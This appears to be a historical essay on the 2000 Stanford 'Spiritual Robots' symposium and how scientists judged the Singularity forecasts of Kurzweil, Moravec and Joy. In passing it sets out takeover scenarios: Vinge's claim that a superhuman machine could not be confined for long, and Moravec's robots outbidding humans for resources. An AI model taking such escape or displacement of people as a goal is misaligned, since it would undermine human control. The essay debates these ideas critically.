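# The 2000 Stanford Symposium on Spiritual Robots and How Scientists Judged Singularity Forecasts

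## The forecasts that were to be judged

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought eight panelists together at Stanford University for a public symposium titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". Its subject came from the work of three of the panelists. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had each published a book in 1999 forecasting that machines would match people within about forty years and then surpass them. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had just published a magazine article in which he took both forecasts seriously and found them frightening. Scientists, engineers and philosophers kept judging such forecasts for the next quarter century on other panels, in reviews and in surveys. One of the larger efforts was a mostly sceptical special report in the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*,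 the magazine of the main engineering society.

The forecasts concerned what most people now call the Singularity, a predicted point after which machines more intelligent than people change the world too fast for people to foresee or follow. Predictions about artificial intelligence had a poor reputation by 2000, so it mattered a good deal who was making them. Experts in the 1950s had expected robots to be cleaning floors within a decade or two. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) repeated a colleague's remark that enthusiasts had been promising superhuman machines for thirty years.

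### Why engineers listened

Joy's article *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*, in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, called Kurzweil the "deservedly famous" inventor of the first reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil had also founded a company that made speech recognition software, and he based an argument on how the software learned. At a symposium whose proceedings appeared in the quarterly Partisan Review (2000), he described training a single computer for years on ten thousand hours of transcribed recordings until it recognised speech fairly well. Anyone with a notebook computer could then load the result. He argued that because people cannot copy what they have learned into one another this way, a machine that reached human subtlety would immediately have an advantage over its makers. It would also be faster, perhaps ten million times as fast as a brain, he thought.

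Moravec's credentials came from his work on robots. At Stanford he had worked on the Stanford Cart, a vehicle with a television camera that a mainframe computer controlled by radio. By 1980 it could get through an obstacle course at 30 metres in five hours. His laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University then found a better way to map a robot's surroundings. It divided the space into a grid of cells and used each noisy sensor reading as statistical evidence that a cell was empty or full. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) compares the 1980 program with its counterpart from 2000. Both processed about 20 stereoscopic views. The 1980 program ran at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) and located a few dozen points. The 2000 program ran at 1,000 MIPS on a Macintosh and mapped a room of eight million cells in nearly photographic detail. Moravec's short answer to why robots had suddenly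 begun to work in the 1990s was computer power.

Joy could say with some justice that he was no Luddite. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote software that other engineers used every day, including the text editor vi and a set of tools that grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. So many people wanted the software that he never finished his PhD. He later co-founded Sun and helped design three microprocessor architectures. Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, noted in July that Joy had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee.

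### What the two books predicted

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He expected a supercomputer to equal the computing power of one human brain by 2009, and a $4,000 machine to do so by 2019. By 2029, he wrote, $1,000 would buy the power of a thousand brains, and machines would routinely pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who conversed with them could not tell them from people. Going from one brain for $4,000 to a thousand for $1,000 is a 4,000-fold improvement, or about twelve doublings in ten years, so Kurzweil was assuming a doubling about every ten months.

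Kurzweil expected uploading, copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer, at about the same time. In a March 1999 interview, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, he said that by 2029 people would be able to scan a brain, record every detail that matters to its processing, and re-create those processes in a computer. By 2040 this would be routine. At the symposium in Partisan Review he imagined a copy of himself made in 2035, which would behave like Ray Kurzweil and claim to be him. He expected humans to be partly non-biological by 2035 or 2040 and foresaw a general merger of human thinking with machine intelligence by 2099. He did not present any of this as a defeat for people.

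Kurzweil used "spiritual" in a narrow sense, to mean conscious. He wrote in the book that "just being—experiencing, being conscious—is spiritual", though he allowed that a spiritual machine might also go to church and meditate. His forecast for 2029 was weaker than a claim that machines would be conscious. As Computer Graphics World (2000) listed it, machines would claim to be conscious and people would largely accept the claim, though some philosophers would disagree. An observer could check whether people accepted the claim without settling whether it was true.

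Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* dealt with robots' bodies as much as their minds. He expected four generations of "universal robots", each with the computing power of a higher animal than the last. The first, by about 2010, would do simple chores but nothing outside its programs. The second would learn slowly from reward and punishment. The third would rehearse actions in a simulated world before trying them, and the fourth, around 2040, would reason abstractly as people do. In his earlier book *Mind Children*, he had imagined uploading a mind by having surgeons replace the brain's neurons one at a time with electronic equivalents, and argued that consciousness would carry over.

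Moravec was blunter than Kurzweil about robots replacing humans. Joy quoted a passage from *Robot* about the rise of the Panama isthmus, which let North American mammals into South America, where they eliminated almost all the native marsupials. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a wholly free market, because robot-run industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this by taxing the robots' output. He did not find the end result tragic. He called the robots "mind children" and recommended that people give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He gave no year for this last step, writing only that it would happen "rather quickly".

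### From brain tissue to a date

Both men got their dates by estimating how much computing a brain does and then asking when a computer would do as much.

Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing capacity from the number of connections between its neurons. *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, an earlier column with the same calculation, starts from 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each. That makes 100 trillion connections, all working at once. At about 200 calculations per second for each connection, the total is 20 million billion, or 2 × 10¹⁶, calculations per second.

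Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the only nervous tissue he thought engineers understood well enough for the purpose. The retina detects edges and movements in about a million patches of the image roughly ten times a second, or ten million detections a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, the result given in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998). In 2000 he calculated by weight instead, at 50,000 MIPS per gram, which gives 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram brain. He rounded this up to "almost 100 million". He called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

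Moravec had a cross-check from chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could use about a thirtieth of his brain's power for chess. Moravec found this plausible, but nobody had measured it, and someone with a different brain estimate could have found a different fraction just as plausible.

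The two totals differ by a factor of 200, and they count different things. Kurzweil counted the events in the tissue, while Moravec counted the instructions an efficient program would need to get the same result. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had once scaled up the same retina by number of neurons instead of by size, which gave 10 trillion operations per second for the whole brain, a tenth of his later figure.

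For the second move both men needed a growth rate. The familiar one was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 but did not think this mattered, because he saw it as one phase of his law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially across successive inventions. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that people build each generation of tools with the previous one, so each advance speeds up the next. People also spend more on improving a technology as it gets cheaper, which raises the growth rate itself. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and engineers then switch to another. As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Chips were the fifth technology in the series,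 after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. The doubling time was three years up to 1950, two years up to 1966, and one year by 2001. Moravec's plot of 150 machines showed a similar fall, from two years to one.

The plots are good evidence of how one quantity, computing speed per dollar, changed in the past. Kurzweil made a much broader claim, that technical progress as a whole was doubling its pace every decade, and he measured that pace by his own judgment of how long major changes of method took. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating molecular machines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil replied that this was a fair estimate at the current pace, but that the accelerating pace would reduce it to 25 calendar years. He also expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Both figures result from counting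 every decade at the pace it reaches only at its end (20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second and so on). If the pace rises smoothly, the hundred years of progress take about 30 years, and the century brings a little under 15,000.

Moravec put a computer in 2000 at 1,000 MIPS and the human brain at 100 million MIPS. Matching the brain requires a 100,000-fold increase in computing speed, or about 17 doublings. That would take about 25 years if speed doubled every 18 months and about 17 years if it doubled every year. The same calculation gives a date for each of his robot generations.

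| Generation of robot | Moravec's comparison | MIPS needed | Year, doubling every 12 months | Year, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | 2002 | 2003 |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | 2007 | 2010 |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | 2012 | 2018 |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | 2017 | 2025 |

Moravec's published dates, 2010 for the first generation and 2040 for the last, are much later than the table's. He allowed more time because commercial robots tended to use techniques about a decade after laboratories first showed them, and because he thought the simulators for the third generation would take thousands of programmers. He also liked to start from an ordinary personal computer, which he reckoned was a million times too weak, and this adds three or four doublings.

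Errors in the brain estimate change the forecast date surprisingly little. Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, and using it postpones the date by only eight to twelve years. Kurzweil wrote in Partisan Review that even an error of a factor of a billion would delay the date by a quarter of a century. A factor of a billion is about 30 doublings, so this again assumes a doubling every ten months. If doubling takes 18 months, the same error adds 45 years. The faster the assumed growth, the less errors in the brain estimate matter and the more the forecast depends on the growth continuing.

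### What the sums leave out

Moravec's own history of the field gives one reason for caution about forecasts based on computing speed per dollar. Computers grew steadily cheaper from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because funding fell as fast as prices did. Researchers went from sharing ten-million-dollar supercomputers to using ten-thousand-dollar workstations. Such forecasts can estimate when a given machine will become affordable, but not whether anyone will buy it for AI.

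A neuron may also do far more than either man assumed. Vinge reported on a workshop that the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate at the time, that hardware would equal the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons were so capable that computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion, or about 33 doublings. Although the participants believed in machine intelligence, the two minorities differed by seven orders of magnitude on the size of the hardware gap, which the forecast dates depended on.

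The largest omission from both multiplications is software, since a computer as fast as a brain does nothing until someone programs it. Vinge thought that writing the software would involve many false starts, and that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had gone well past the human level. In Partisan Review's *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil said that far fewer people doubted the hardware than before, and that the remaining question was whether the software of human intelligence would exist.

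Kurzweil proposed taking the software from the brain, either by working out how each region operates or, failing that, by scanning the whole brain and copying it without fully understanding it. Moravec expected engineers to proceed in small steps. Evolution had reached human intelligence through a chain of working animals, without a theory of how the mind works, and he thought engineers could do the same with a chain of working robots. By his comparison, large computers gained about as much capacity in a decade as the largest nervous systems had gained in a hundred million years. These are reasons to expect that the software will come, but they don't show when, because charts of instructions per second don't measure progress in brain scanning or robot programming.

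### The intelligence explosion

A Singularity would require machines to surpass human intelligence, and the argument that they would do so is older than either book. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, thought instead that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and that no one could confine it for long. He also thought competition between countries and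 firms would defeat any attempt to forbid it. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed, however, that if machines never became able to automate design work, hardware progress would eventually level off for lack of designers, and the runaway improvement would never start.

### What Joy took from Kurzweil

Joy dated his own unease to the autumn of 1998. He and Kurzweil had both spoken at Telecosm, a technology conference, and Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear someone he respected make a strong case that they were near. Kurzweil gave him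 part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication, and after reading it Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers.

One passage in it troubled Joy most. It describes people handing more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is so complex that switching them off would amount to suicide. In its other scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else. The reader learns only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. He began showing the passage to friends, along with Moravec's example of the marsupials. The computer designer Danny Hillis, whose judgement he trusted above anyone's, told him that the changes would come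 gradually and people would get used to them.

Joy argued in his article that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products could copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and protected information, while an engineered plague or a self-copying machine might need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would give up research into technologies too dangerous to spread, and he later defended this proposal at the Stanford symposium.

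Joy relied on Kurzweil and Moravec for the timing of intelligent robots. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to falter around 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical, and he extended the trend by another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". That increase is twenty doublings at 18 months each, the ordinary rate. Joy knew microprocessors at first hand, so his view on the growth of computing power carried weight. But he added nothing to what Kurzweil and Moravec had said about how much computing power a mind requires, so his article is not a third, independent estimate.

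His own experience suggested a later date. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and after twenty years of trying he still could not make computers as reliable as he wanted. This worried him more, because the people building the robots would be people who overestimate their ability to design things.

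## The Stanford panel on how soon machines could match people

At Stanford on 1 April 2000, Kurzweil and Moravec defended their forecasts of when machines would match people. Two other panelists, John Holland and John Koza, had spent their careers getting computers to learn, and both thought it would take much longer. Hofstadter had chosen a panel on which almost nobody doubted that machines could match people eventually.

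### How Hofstadter chose the panel

Hofstadter had run similar public events before. In 1997, as a visiting scholar at Stanford's Center for Computer-Assisted Research in the Humanities, he organised a series of symposia on whether computers were approaching human creativity. Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* described him as a vocal critic of several major artificial intelligence projects.

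Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, was among those who forwarded the announcement for the 2000 event by email, three days beforehand (Engelbart, 2000, *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*). In it, the organisers called Kurzweil's and Moravec's scenarios surrealistic and often shocking, but insisted that the two books were "not the works of crackpots" because the national press had reviewed them, often very favourably. Press reviews are weak evidence about a forecast in computer science, and the organisers cited no verdict from computer scientists.

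Stanford's computer science and philosophy departments, its Symbolic Systems Program and its Center for the Study of Language and Information sponsored the event. The other sponsors were a humanities organisation that had previously hosted Hofstadter, a television channel and the business school's futurist club. The organisers billed Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and Holland as primary speakers. The other panelists were Koza, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly and the radio astronomer Frank Drake, who led the search for signals from extraterrestrials. With Hofstadter as moderator, there were nine people on stage.

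The organisers also credited Moravec with founding Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, which seems to be a mistake. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) said that Raj Reddy founded the institute and Moravec founded the university's mobile robot laboratory. An earlier version of the announcement, posted on 27 March in Powers's *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?* (2000), called Moravec only a pioneer of mobile robot research. The organisers were asking people to take the books seriously partly because of who had written them, so the error mattered a little.

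Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel, though listeners disagreed about how. One remembered him admitting that he had invited nobody from the anti-technology movement, so Joy had to represent that side alone. Another replied that the missing people were those who think intelligence requires a biological brain. The second version fits better with The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, which a listener wrote four days later. It reports that Hofstadter wanted people who already assumed that an artificial system might be sentient, and did not want another debate about whether one could be. This kept out people like Searle, who had told Kurzweil in 1998 that robots could not be conscious.

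Choosing panelists who agreed that machines can think let the discussion focus on when they would, but it also means the panel doesn't show how many scientists shared that premise. Only two panelists, Holland and Koza, worked in a field that overlapped with the forecast about timing and had not made or adopted it themselves. Merkle's field was nanotechnology, and Drake talked mostly about listening for signals from aliens.

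The event was free and ran from 1:00 to 5:30 p.m. on a Saturday. The Integrity Papers put the overflow crowd at 700 to 800, an estimate from an attendee who was seated by 11:00 a.m.

In June *Dr. Dobb's*, a programmers' magazine, began putting recordings of the symposium on its web channel TechNetCast. *spiritual robots replace us?* (Tripathi, 2000) listed broadcasts on four days that month, with the talks by Drake, Merkle and Koza still to come. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* praised the symposium as the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years, but Foresight promoted nanotechnology and counted Merkle among its people.

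Transcripts survive of two talks, Kelly's and Moravec's. Moravec's was posted without his name, but he was the only panelist who had worked on the Stanford Cart. What Kurzweil, Holland and Koza said is known mostly from notes that listeners wrote up afterwards, which can be wrong. The Integrity Papers report Moravec as saying that computers had reached 10 MIPS, but in the transcript he said 1,000. Listeners also differed over the question Hofstadter would rather have asked. In a message that More (2000) quoted the next day in *Re*, it was "Who will be we in 2100?", but in the other account it was "Who will be 'we' in '93?"

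### Kurzweil's curves and Moravec's vacuum cleaner

Kurzweil spoke first. One listener found the talk dull because it repeated the exponential and double-exponential curves of computing speed from his book. (In a double exponential, the growth rate itself keeps growing.) The listener was more interested in his remark that something like Moore's law also applies to software.

Moravec spoke after Joy and began by answering him. People had feared dynamite as well, he said, and the knowledge of how to make it had spread everywhere without destroying society. An engineered disease might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had made it. He put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", because a firm that makes a process slightly better grows at its competitors' expense. He recalled the slogan of American manufacturers in the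 1980s, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". His timetable also depended on nobody slowing the work down.

Moravec said that Kurzweil had covered nearly everything about machine intelligence except the route to it. Kurzweil wanted to reverse-engineer the brain, while Moravec expected intelligence to grow out of an industry that sold useful robots. He spent most of his talk explaining why no such industry existed yet.

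In the 1960s, factory vehicles followed wires buried in the floor, using circuits with a couple of vacuum tubes. In the 1980s, vehicles with microprocessors steered by markers on the walls or by programs written for one route. Few firms bought either kind, because a specialist had to install them and return whenever the layout changed. Robot cleaning machines also failed because paying a specialist to map every room cost more than paying someone the minimum wage to push a cleaner through it. Only a couple of hundred security robots were patrolling warehouses.

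Moravec thought better maps would solve this. Research robots that used two-dimensional maps could run down hallways for about a day before they got lost or stuck. He estimated that three-dimensional maps would extend this to months, making the robots good enough to sell. Building such a map from camera images about once a second took 1,000 MIPS, and computers had only just become that fast.

He had looked for an animal with a nervous system of that size and settled on the guppy. He admitted that the match depended on the method of comparison, and that simulating every neuron in the fish would take more computing.

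He predicted that within five years factory vehicles would use three-dimensional maps, and ordinary workers would teach them new routes by leading them along. Before 2010, a household vacuum cleaner would explore the house, build its own map and clean when nobody was home. It would empty itself at a docking station, and the owner would clear the dust about once a month. Larger machines with arms would then put things away and scrub surfaces. These would lead to the first universal robot, perhaps as soon as 2010, and the three later generations would take thirty or forty years in all.

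Moravec explained in his talk how he thought later generations of robots would get from moving about to reasoning. When an action turns out differently from its rehearsal in the simulator, a third-generation robot corrects the simulator, which gradually becomes a good model of the house and the people in it. Such a robot would know that its owner liked to watch *The X-Files* and could hold a simple conversation about its plans for the day, but it would understand nothing outside the house. A fourth-generation robot adds a reasoning program, which uses abstract descriptions from the simulator to make a plan and then tests the plan in the simulator. Moravec argued that a machine's understanding comes from keeping its abstract ideas tied to a model that it keeps correcting against the world.

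This timetable depended on sales as much as on chips, since each product had to earn enough to pay for the next. Moravec called the market for the earlier machines "extremely anemic". He had reason to expect better for the first products because the time between failures had risen from a day to months. But his forecast of human-level intelligence depends on the simulator and the reasoning program, and he had no such measurement for either.

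### Holland's three objections

Holland had lived through an earlier round of optimism. In the early 1950s, he told Husbands in *An Interview with John Holland*, he worked at IBM on the company's first commercial computer. Engineers built the prototype by day. At night Holland used it to run one of the first artificial neural networks, while his colleague Arthur Samuel ran a program that learned to play checkers. Holland later invented genetic algorithms, programs that keep a population of candidate solutions and breed new ones by recombining and mutating the best. He thought AI researchers had held their field back by neglecting learning for decades.

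Listeners described his remarks at Stanford as short and mild. He began by saying that software had not followed Moore's law. He also asked Kurzweil to explain the claim that it had, and Kurzweil mentioned only better tools for programmers.

Kurzweil could have given a better answer, at least for some kinds of software. The mathematician Martin Grötschel later calculated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. He attributed about a thousandfold of the speedup to faster computers and about 43,000-fold to better algorithms. But problems of this kind have an exact mathematical theory of what a solution looks like. Nobody had such a theory of intelligence, so Holland could have accepted these figures and kept his objection.

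The figures for AI itself came much later. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated how much computing it takes to train a language model to a fixed level of performance. The amount needed halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months, and even the slow end of that range is faster than Moore's law. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the gain came from the move to the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They also found that the transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computing. So software did keep up with hardware in the end, partly because hardware had become fast enough for a better design to help. A researcher in 2000 would have had trouble predicting this, since the advantage is small on small machines.

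Holland's second objection was that some problems grow faster than chips improve, and his example was the board game Go. Enlarging a Go board from 18 lines a side to 19 adds 37 points, each of which can be empty, black or white. That multiplies the number of arrangements by 3³⁷, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁷. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, a program that searches through possible positions would need nearly 90 years of improvement to make up for the extra line.

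One attendee reported that Holland put the ratio of Go to chess at 10³⁰, which doesn't match the known counts. The computer scientist John Tromp calculated the exact number of legal Go positions for boards up to full size and estimated the number for chess.

| Game | Legal positions, roughly | Compared with chess |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 × 9 board | 10³⁸ | a five-millionth |
| Chess | 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 1 |
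| Go, 13 × 13 board | 4 × 10⁷⁹ | 10³⁵ times |
| Go, 19 × 19 board | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 4 × 10¹²⁵ times |

Either the attendee misheard or Holland was measuring something else. A typical position has about 250 possible moves in Go and about 35 in chess, so a Go search tree has about seven times as many branches at each move. After 35 moves the trees differ by a factor of 10³⁰, which may be where the number came from. The objection doesn't depend on the exact number, because faster chips couldn't come close to making up any of these ratios.

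Holland was still using Go as an example in May 2006, when he told Husbands that "we still don't have a decent Go playing programme". He said Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion without recognising patterns at all, but he thought a problem like Go could not be solved without something roughly like the human ability to recognise patterns and learn from them.

Ten years after that, in March 2016, a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Google DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict strong players' moves, using 30 million positions from their games. The network then improved by playing against itself, as Samuel's checkers program had done at IBM. A second network learned to predict the likely winner from a position. Guided by the two networks, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its first match against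 a professional than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

Holland was therefore right that faster search would not solve Go. Nineteen years of chips doubling every 18 months gives a factor of about 6,500, which is tiny compared with the numbers in the table. He was also right about what would solve it. But the example does not support his conclusion about timing. He chose Go to show that computing speed was not enough, and within sixteen years it was solved by a method that needed a great deal of computing speed. Holland died in August 2015, two months before AlphaGo won that first match, which DeepMind kept quiet until January.

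His third and most general objection was that predictions thirty years ahead fail unless they rest on a strong theory, and scientists understood intelligence only slightly. He compared the problem to fusion power, which physicists had worked on for five decades with billions of dollars and every incentive to succeed. They had not got far, he said, because their theory was not good enough.

People in the audience raised the same point in other ways. One asked whether an intelligent program written a hundred years later could run on a computer of 2000. Kurzweil and Moravec both said no, because the machines lacked the storage and the speed. The listener who recorded this exchange accepted the point about storage but could not see why a slow computer would not simply think slowly. Someone else described a robot that walked with only twelve transistors and an analog feedback circuit, while robots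 with fast digital computers could barely walk. Moravec replied that digital computers would be cheaper in the long run, even if they had to be far more complex. He may be right, but the robot was still an example of a good design outperforming a large amount of computing.

Holland's third objection combines a claim about building intelligent machines with a claim about predicting them, and the two have fared differently. Engineers did not need a strong theory to build capable machines. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and they can now converse, write software and prove theorems. Nobody derived these abilities in advance from a theory of intelligence. From about 2020, researchers found they could predict how a model's errors would fall as they increased its size, training data and computing. But this is a pattern observed in data, much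 like Kurzweil's curve for chips, and it does not explain why a model that predicts words well can also reason.

The claim about prediction has held up better. Kurzweil expected the software to come from scanned brains, and Moravec expected it to come from household robots. It came from neither, and a forecaster who gets the date roughly right but the route wrong is partly lucky. In the 2006 interview, Holland said he became very cautious when he heard people promise to download human brains within twenty years, which no one had done by 2026. He thought the promise at least as far-fetched as some of the early claims in AI.

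He was just as frank with Husbands about his own forecasts. In the 1950s he had believed that Samuel's approach to games would bring tremendous advances within a decade or two. He was right about the method, but his timing was off by about forty years. His doubts about forecasts made without theory came partly from having made such a forecast himself.

### Koza's price for a second of thought

Koza's objection concerned the amount of computation required. He had invented genetic programming, which applies Holland's idea to computer programs. The computer starts with a population of random programs, tests how well each does a task, and breeds the better ones over many generations. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) recalled his 1992 book's claim that virtually every problem in AI can be recast as a search for a computer program. In his view, the computation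 needed to produce intelligence was the computation needed to find the right program.

Koza told the Stanford audience that he had often tried to evolve a program for some tiny part of human perception or intelligence, equivalent to perhaps one second of brain activity, and that each attempt had taken about 10¹⁵ operations. The operation count comes from a listener who admitted being unsure of the details, and Koza could not have measured the equivalence to one second of brain activity.

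A computer running at 1,000 MIPS, Moravec's figure for the year 2000, performs a billion operations a second and would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, for Koza's search. The listener wrote that it takes months on a standard PC, which fits a machine about ten times slower. By either count, the computer takes about a million seconds or more to learn what a brain does in one second.

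This comparison mixes up two quantities. Kurzweil and Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind, while Koza was estimating the computation needed to produce one, and the two can be very different. Moravec's estimate for running a brain comes to 10¹⁴ operations for each second of thought, a tenth of Koza's figure. Kurzweil's comes to 2 × 10¹⁶, twenty times Koza's figure, so by his count, evolving a second of thought would take less computation than thinking it. The three estimates are so hard to reconcile that none of them deserves much weight.

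The reply came from Kurzweil's point about his speech recognition software, that anyone can copy a trained program. Researchers would have to perform the 10¹⁵ operations only once. Within days, subscribers to a mailing list for transhumanists (people who believe humans should use technology to go beyond the limits of their bodies and minds) took up the argument. In *RE*, Bradbury (2000) wrote that the materials for a brain cost only a few dollars and that the long training makes it expensive. He expected intelligence to become very cheap once people could copy the training.

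Bradbury was answering another subscriber, who had pointed out that a machine capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second was already under construction for about $100 million. Such a machine would finish Koza's search in one second. The subscriber expected million-dollar systems to be that fast in a decade or so. That requires a hundredfold fall in price, or a little under seven doublings of computing power per dollar, which takes ten years at the usual rate.

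The first brain would still have to learn before it could be copied, however. Suppose that each second of a person's first twenty years had to be learned separately, at Koza's figure of about 10¹⁵ operations each. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so the total would be 6 × 10²³ operations, or twenty million years on a computer of 2000. OpenAI used about half that many operations to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. The similarity is a coincidence, since people don't learn each second separately, and what a child learns one day makes later learning easier. Still, by 2020 one company could afford a computation of roughly this size, which had looked absurd in 2000.

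The subscriber whom Bradbury answered had a better objection, that researchers might evolve small components on practical machines but "putting it all together is a big problem". Copying does not solve that problem. Bradbury agreed that the interesting part would be whatever chose between the components' results. Neither Koza's figure nor Kurzweil's reply accounts for the resources this would take.

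Koza's later work does not suggest that he saw the number as a permanent barrier. In the 2010 paper he counted 76 results from genetic programming that competed with human work, including circuits that human inventors had patented. He found that these results generally became more numerous and complex as computing power increased, and he predicted that Moore's law would bring more of them. Kurzweil had made a similar argument in 2000.

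Koza's figure also covered only evolutionary learning, the kind he knew best. Evolution tries out changes and keeps those that help, so most of the computing goes on failures. Engineers train today's neural networks by calculating which way to change each adjustable number to reduce the error, which gets far more out of each trial. The computing needed for learning in 2000 therefore depended heavily on the method a researcher used.

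### Kelly's "no way"

Kelly was the only panelist to promise an answer to the question in the symposium's title, and he took it one word at a time, starting from the end. In his talk, given in full in *Spiritual Robots* (Kelly, 2000), he counted time in generations of 25 years. Civilisation has lasted about 400 generations, while people have had the idea of robots for perhaps eight and electronic computers for two. The forecasters were proposing a change as great as the start of civilisation within the next four. Kelly did not say this was impossible, but he thought people should grasp the size of the claim.

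When he got to the word "replace", he explained why he doubted the forecast. New species rarely replace old ones, he said. They usually find a place among existing species, and those that die out mostly do so because of comets or their own internal troubles. He thought the same was true of technologies. He also denied that intelligence is a ladder with people on the top rung. He held up a pocket calculator and said it was already better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, yet nobody felt threatened by it. He expected people to build a million or two different kinds of mind, each good at different things. When he answered "No way" to the question of whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100, the audience applauded.

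The biological argument is weaker than it sounded. In Moravec's example of the South American marsupials, newcomers did eliminate the natives. If replacement is rare in nature but does happen when a strong competitor enters a closed territory, then it matters whether robots resemble that competitor, and we can't determine that by counting species.

Kelly's prediction of a million specialists also looks weaker now, because the language models of the 2020s are general. The same model translates, writes programs and does arithmetic, though its makers did not design it separately for each task. Kelly also weakened his own argument near the end of the talk, when he guessed that technology would in time do everything people do, though he insisted that it would do so as a million different species and not as one. Moravec's argument about the price of matter, energy and space would still apply, because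 a million specialists that together outbid people for land and power would have the same effect as one general robot. Kelly said people would then do "anything we want to do", but he did not explain how they would afford it.

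## The Stanford panel on whether to stop dangerous research

Joy spoke second that afternoon, between Kurzweil and Moravec. He accepted that the technologies were coming and did not dispute the two men's dates, but he argued that people should give up some of the technologies. One listener thought that Koza sided with Joy, that Merkle and Moravec opposed him, and that Kurzweil mostly agreed with Merkle and Moravec.

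### Joy's case

Joy feared the new technologies mainly because their products could copy themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler had calculated how fast such copies could multiply. The book popularised molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecule-sized machines to build things atom by atom. If one such machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours, provided the raw materials lasted. Joy feared that a laboratory accident could release machines like these and that they would consume the living world, an outcome nanotechnologists called "gray goo".

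One listener reported that he talked mainly about disease at Stanford. He said people would soon be able to make extremely virulent germs in their basements, and that if only a few of the world's millions of dangerous people did so, everyone would be doomed. He reminded the audience that medieval armies had catapulted plague victims over city walls.

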